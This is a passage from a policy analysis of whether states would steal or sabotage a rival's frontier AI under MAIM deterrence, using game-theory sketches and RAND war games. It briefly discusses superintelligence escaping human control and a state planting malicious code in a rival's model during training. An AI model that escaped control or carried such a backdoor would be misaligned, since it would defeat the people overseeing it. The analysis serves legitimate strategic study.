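Theft plays only a small part in these strategists' argument, although a stolen copy would seem to remove much of the lagging state's disadvantage. One reason is that the benefit might not last long enough. If the leader's AI has begun to do all its own research, the leader may be far ahead again after the two months a lagging state might spend getting a stolen model to run. Delaney also notes that China's shortage of compute might keep it from competing even with the same models as the United States.

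Stealing a copy also does not protect a state from a superintelligence that nobody controls. If a government fears that the leader's AI will escape, theft gives that government a second dangerous system and leaves the first one running. Only halting or delaying the leader's work reduces that danger. This is probably the strongest reason to expect sabotage from a state that could steal, but it applies only to a government that takes the risk of losing control seriously.

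Other writers think theft could make sabotage unnecessary. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, write that China could very likely steal an American model, which might keep it competitive even if its own industry fell behind. If the gap between the two countries stayed small, neither could dominate the other, and China would have less reason to risk a war by attacking American data centres.

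A reader who defended MAIM in the comments on their essay accepted much of this. The reader wrote that the difference in ability between the two states is what matters, and that stealing weights is "arguably a type of maiming attack" because it reduces that difference. On that definition, MAIM no longer predicts sabotage in particular, only that a threatened state will do something about the leader's advantage, which could be theft as long as theft worked.

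Hendrycks and Khoja themselves come close to this position when they discuss weaker countries. They suggest that a state such as Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' AI projects or stealing their best models. So a leading state that made theft impossible would not necessarily be safer. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage, because China can hope to compete.

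### When would a state attack?

A nuclear power knows to retaliate when the other side launches its missiles. Wildeford and Delaney see no such clear trigger in AI development. The United States could enlarge its training runs gradually without ever taking a step that plainly justified an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose the start of an intelligence recursion as the line, and they argue that a line can deter without being exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threshold. Delaney gives a similar example: Russia doesn't know exactly when a NATO country would shoot down an intruding jet or drone, but it is probably more cautious than it would be if NATO never fired.

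These examples show that vague threats can work, but they involve events that the defender can see. A recursion would be harder to recognise. Suppose a company's AI does nine-tenths of its research while people still choose the projects. The recursion hasn't started by Hendrycks and Khoja's definition, which requires full autonomy, but the company may already be pulling away from its rivals. A state that waited for people to leave the process entirely might act too late.

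In a critique of what deterrence would require, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that recursive AI self-improvement could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. If Abecassis is right, only states that had already broken into the leader's systems or had missiles ready could respond.

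### Seeing what the leader is doing

A state also has to know how far the leader has got. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Jason Ross Arnold, another critic of MAIM, objects that rivals can't observe each other's AI development well and that a sudden advance could catch them off guard. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warn that poor intelligence might lead a state to attack too early. Wildeford and Delaney add that a developer could spread its training over many sites or hide it underground, and that even an open project might not reveal how dangerous its AI was.

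Hendrycks and Khoja accept these dangers but say that any race to superintelligence would have them. They want states to reduce the dangers by agreeing to AI-assisted inspections of data centres and to ways of checking where chips are. Deterrence would give governments a reason to accept such measures, which they might otherwise refuse. But the states would need good information about each other before they had agreed on how to get it.

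Delaney is more confident that China would notice what was happening, since American companies can't keep Chinese intelligence out. How China would interpret it is less certain. Delaney thinks doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence is more common among influential figures in China than in America. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, likewise finds that Beijing is giving more priority to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks, but that AGI isn't the guiding goal there that it is in Silicon Valley. A government that doesn't expect superintelligence has no reason to attack a data centre to prevent it, though it might still steal a useful model.

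Poor information is a greater problem for a saboteur than for a thief. A state that overestimates the leader's model and steals it has wasted an operation, but can discover the mistake by testing the copy, whereas a state that bombs the data centre on the same mistaken belief may have started a war needlessly. Theft can therefore provide the intelligence that MAIM requires, because testing a copy of the weights shows what the leader's AI can do more directly than an agent's reports. The results could reassure a government that had feared something worse, or convince it that it had to act. They wouldn't reveal the abilities of a newer model still in training, the one the government would most need to know about.

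### Would enough of the attacks succeed?

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates the objection he made with Rehman and Mueller in their RAND commentary. To stop a rival's AI development, a state would have to hit hundreds of targets, and neither the United States nor China can do that without nuclear weapons. Each knows this about the other, so a threat to do so isn't credible. Wildeford and Delaney similarly argue that a developer can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move its training elsewhere.

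Delaney's review replies that most AI compute is still concentrated in a few places, and that a leader that dispersed or buried it would lose time in which the lagging state could catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja also count the burden of this protection as a success for deterrence. A leader that kept racing would move more slowly, and by refusing to negotiate, it would reveal its intentions to other states.

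Neither reply fully answers Mazarr. Concentration helps an attacker only if it can reach the sites, and making the leader spend more on protection would affect it much less than stopping it. But the saboteur might not need to destroy anything. Delaney suggests that China could hide malicious code in an American model during training, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then be afraid to use the model for military purposes, which are the ones that would threaten China. Making such a claim would take far fewer resources than attacking hundreds of sites, and it would be most believable if the Americans had already found Chinese intruders in their systems.

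### Would the leader give way?

Even an effective threat might not make the leader stop. Rehman and colleagues point out that a state that halts its AI programme loses roughly what it would lose in an attack. It may as well continue and hope the attack fails.

A simple calculation shows where this argument holds. Let V be the value of success to the leader, p the chance that sabotage stops it, and C any further cost of being attacked. Continuing is then worth

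(1 − p)V − pC

If halting is worth nothing and C is zero, the leader should continue however likely sabotage is. This can change if the two states are able to agree to slow down together. With V at 100, p at 80 per cent and C at zero, continuing is worth 20, so the leader should accept any agreement it values at more than 20. The threat of sabotage can therefore make an agreement attractive, but it is unlikely to make the leader halt alone.

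Delaney expects China would have to offer such an agreement. If China attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate. If China feared superintelligence enough to attack, it would probably accept limits on its own work too. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly call deterrence an "organic pathway toward cooperation".

The risk of escalation could also deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They think missile strikes on a data centre would be riskier still. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report, is less worried about cyber sabotage. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as saying that cyberattacks to sabotage AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation".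 Past cyber operations support his view, but none did damage that would take six months to repair.

Governments today also see AI training as ordinary business and an attack on a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials grasp what superintelligence could do, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Delaney accepts the comparison but doubts that China would rethink its policy in time. Most governments already spy on one another's companies, so theft is the easier choice for officials who aren't yet convinced that anything unusual is happening.

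In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it. This strategy does not rely on either side's restraint. A lagging state could expect to gain less from sabotaging such a leader. It might also have less to fear, since the leader would be preparing for others to have advanced AI.

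### How much security does MAIM need?

MAIM requires each side to be able to damage the other's AI projects, so the leader can't protect its own too well. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. For readers who favour MAIM, Delaney suggests more specifically that the United States shouldn't try to reach security level 5, which is meant to stop the most capable states. Chinese cyberattacks would then be more likely to work, and China would have less need to use missiles. Delaney also suggests building data centres in remote places, away from important military or civilian sites, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

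Security has to be tight enough to stop the model from spreading to other states, criminals or terrorists, as MIRI has pointed out, but loose enough for a rival power to sabotage it. That would be roughly level 4 on RAND's security scale.

A great power that could get past these defences to damage a training run could probably also copy the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect to prevent this, since they consider security against a superpower implausible. But if China can steal each new American model, it has less reason to fear a monopoly and so less reason to sabotage. Their proposal would therefore leave China able to steal models, though they expect it to choose sabotage. Sabotage would become the better choice mainly when a copy was no longer enough, either because China lacked the chips to use it or because it feared that nobody could control the original.

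Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite policy, in which the United States hardens its projects, hides their progress and commits itself to massive retaliation. This would make both theft and sabotage harder. They call the policy risky, and Hendrycks and Khoja think a weaker state might choose war in that situation.

### Sabotage as a prisoner's dilemma

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory to model the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Root finds that mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth but that the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

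Root's abstract doesn't give the payoffs, but these illustrative numbers produce the same result. Each cell lists state A's payoff first, then state B's.

| | B leaves A alone | B sabotages A |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves B alone | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A sabotages B | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B leaves A alone, A gets 4 by sabotaging and only 3 by holding back. If B sabotages, A gets 2 by sabotaging and 1 by holding back. Sabotage is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so they sabotage each other and get 2 each, instead of the 3 each they would get if both held back.

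Players who meet repeatedly can often do better, because each can punish the other later. With these numbers, a state that sabotages a cooperative rival gains one point immediately but loses one in every later round, because the rival now sabotages too. Restraint is the better choice if the state expects more than one further round. Root nevertheless finds that repetition, the prospect of "wonder weapons" and the possibility of preemptive strikes all make the contest less stable. A plausible explanation is that a state expecting AI to settle the contest soon doesn't expect many more rounds. The victim also can't punish sabotage it doesn't recognise, and sabotage is difficult to recognise if it looks like a chip fault.

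Root's abstract mentions only cooperation and sabotage as policies, not theft. The model can explain why two states might sabotage each other when they could have left each other alone, but comparing sabotage with theft would require a third option. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) also uses the prisoner's dilemma, but in its version each state chooses whether to race to AGI or hold back to manage the risks. A state that steals in order to race would therefore be making the same choice as one that builds everything itself.

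Theft can be added by asking how much a state minds the leader's progress compared with how much it values its own. Suppose that it counts each month of its own progress as 1 point and each month of the leader's progress as a loss of w points. If theft would advance it by g months and sabotage would set the leader back by h months, it prefers sabotage when

wh > g

In the worked comparison for a state six months behind, theft gained the state five months, while sabotage delayed the leader by half a month. The state would then choose sabotage only if w were more than 10, meaning that it cared more than ten times as much about delaying the leader by a month as about gaining a month itself. If sabotage instead caused the six-month delay in Delaney's second claim, w would need to be only slightly more than 0.8, so a government that cared equally about both would choose sabotage.

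Those who expect theft and those who expect sabotage may therefore disagree mainly about how much damage sabotage can do and how frightened the lagging state will be, rather than about how states reason. The calculation leaves out retaliation, which would probably be much more severe for an attack that caused six months' delay than for one that caused two weeks'. It also shows that a state needn't choose, since the gains from theft and sabotage add up to g + wh if neither interferes with the other.

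Root's last version of the model adds shared dangers, such as AI that escapes control or spreads to people who misuse it. These dangers could give both states a reason to cooperate to keep the technology from spreading. A state that had been stealing models would have to be willing to stop, at least where its thefts made the models easier for others to obtain.

### What players chose in war games

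War games are another way to study these choices, because players must respond to a crisis without knowing how it ends. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots. Participants advised an imaginary American president after learning that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company asked for government support, saying it had already passed a threshold that amounted to AGI.

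Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended countering China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage in exchange for an understanding with China. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if the government had to bypass its normal procedures.

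These results fit part of the argument for MAIM, since the players who most feared a rival's lead were the most willing to act against it. But Hendrycks and Khoja also expect the prospect of losing control of AI to make sabotage more likely, and in the exercise the players who worried about that favoured an agreement.

Six runs are too few to support firm conclusions, and all the players played the American side. The United States was not clearly behind, since an American company said it had reached AGI. The report's key takeaways group all measures against China's progress, so they don't show whether players preferred theft or sabotage. The roughly 25 tabletop exercises that Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on for *AI 2027* aren't independent evidence for the theft in that scenario, because they helped shape it.

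### Can a state do both?

CNAS recommends that the United States prepare for both sabotage and theft. The country should hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and it should get ready to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops it first. Theft comes second because there is no finished system to steal until China has AGI, and by then it is too late for prevention. CNAS doesn't think AGI would automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth or military power. That would take time, so a later theft would still be worthwhile.

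In *AI 2027*, China acts in the opposite order, stealing an intermediate model to stay in the race and only later trying to slow the leader. Both orders make sense if a state steals whatever useful model already exists and sabotages only the one it can't allow the leader to finish.

The same intrusion can often be used for both theft and sabotage. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) calls attack a "lesser included case of espionage", which suggests that an intruder who can spy can usually do damage too. With AI, though, a thief needs a way to send out a very large file, while a saboteur needs permission to change files or the software that handles them. A state that has recruited an engineer with wide access may have both. Hendrycks and Khoja note that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already routinely spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their systems,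 so a state may be ready for either theft or sabotage before its leaders have chosen.

A state that uses its access for sabotage may lose that access. Suppose a spy supplies secrets worth 0.2 months of the leader's progress each month and has a 10 per cent chance of being caught in any month. The spy would last ten months on average and supply two months' worth of progress. If sabotage would certainly expose the spy, it would narrow the gap more than continued spying only if it delayed the leader by more than two months. Dean's forecast for a whole year of Chinese hacking is far below two months.

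Sabotage becomes more attractive near the end of a race. If the leader will reach superintelligence in three months, the spy can supply at most 0.6 months (about 18 days) of progress before then, so a sabotage operation that delayed the leader by three weeks would be worth more. The state would also lose little by using the spy's access for sabotage if it learned that investigators were about to find the spy. A leader that has tolerated years of theft could therefore face a sudden attack from the same intruders, even if the rival's abilities had not changed in any way that would have warned it.

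Sabotaging the leader also slows a state that relies on copying the leader's models. If such a state plans both theft and sabotage, it should copy the latest model first and sabotage only work that it doesn't expect to steal. Even then, the leader will probably tighten security after the attack, which makes the next theft harder.

Threatening sabotage is even harder to combine with theft. To deter the leader, a state has to convince it that its projects are vulnerable, perhaps by causing a small failure or revealing that it has broken in, whereas a thief wants the leader to believe its projects are secure. Once the state reveals its access, the leader's engineers will look for the intruder and close the routes used for theft. If the leader also discovers that the state has been copying its models while demanding that it slow down, it will have reason to suspect that the state wants to win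 the race rather than stop it. That would make it much harder to get the joint slowdown that the threat was meant to achieve.
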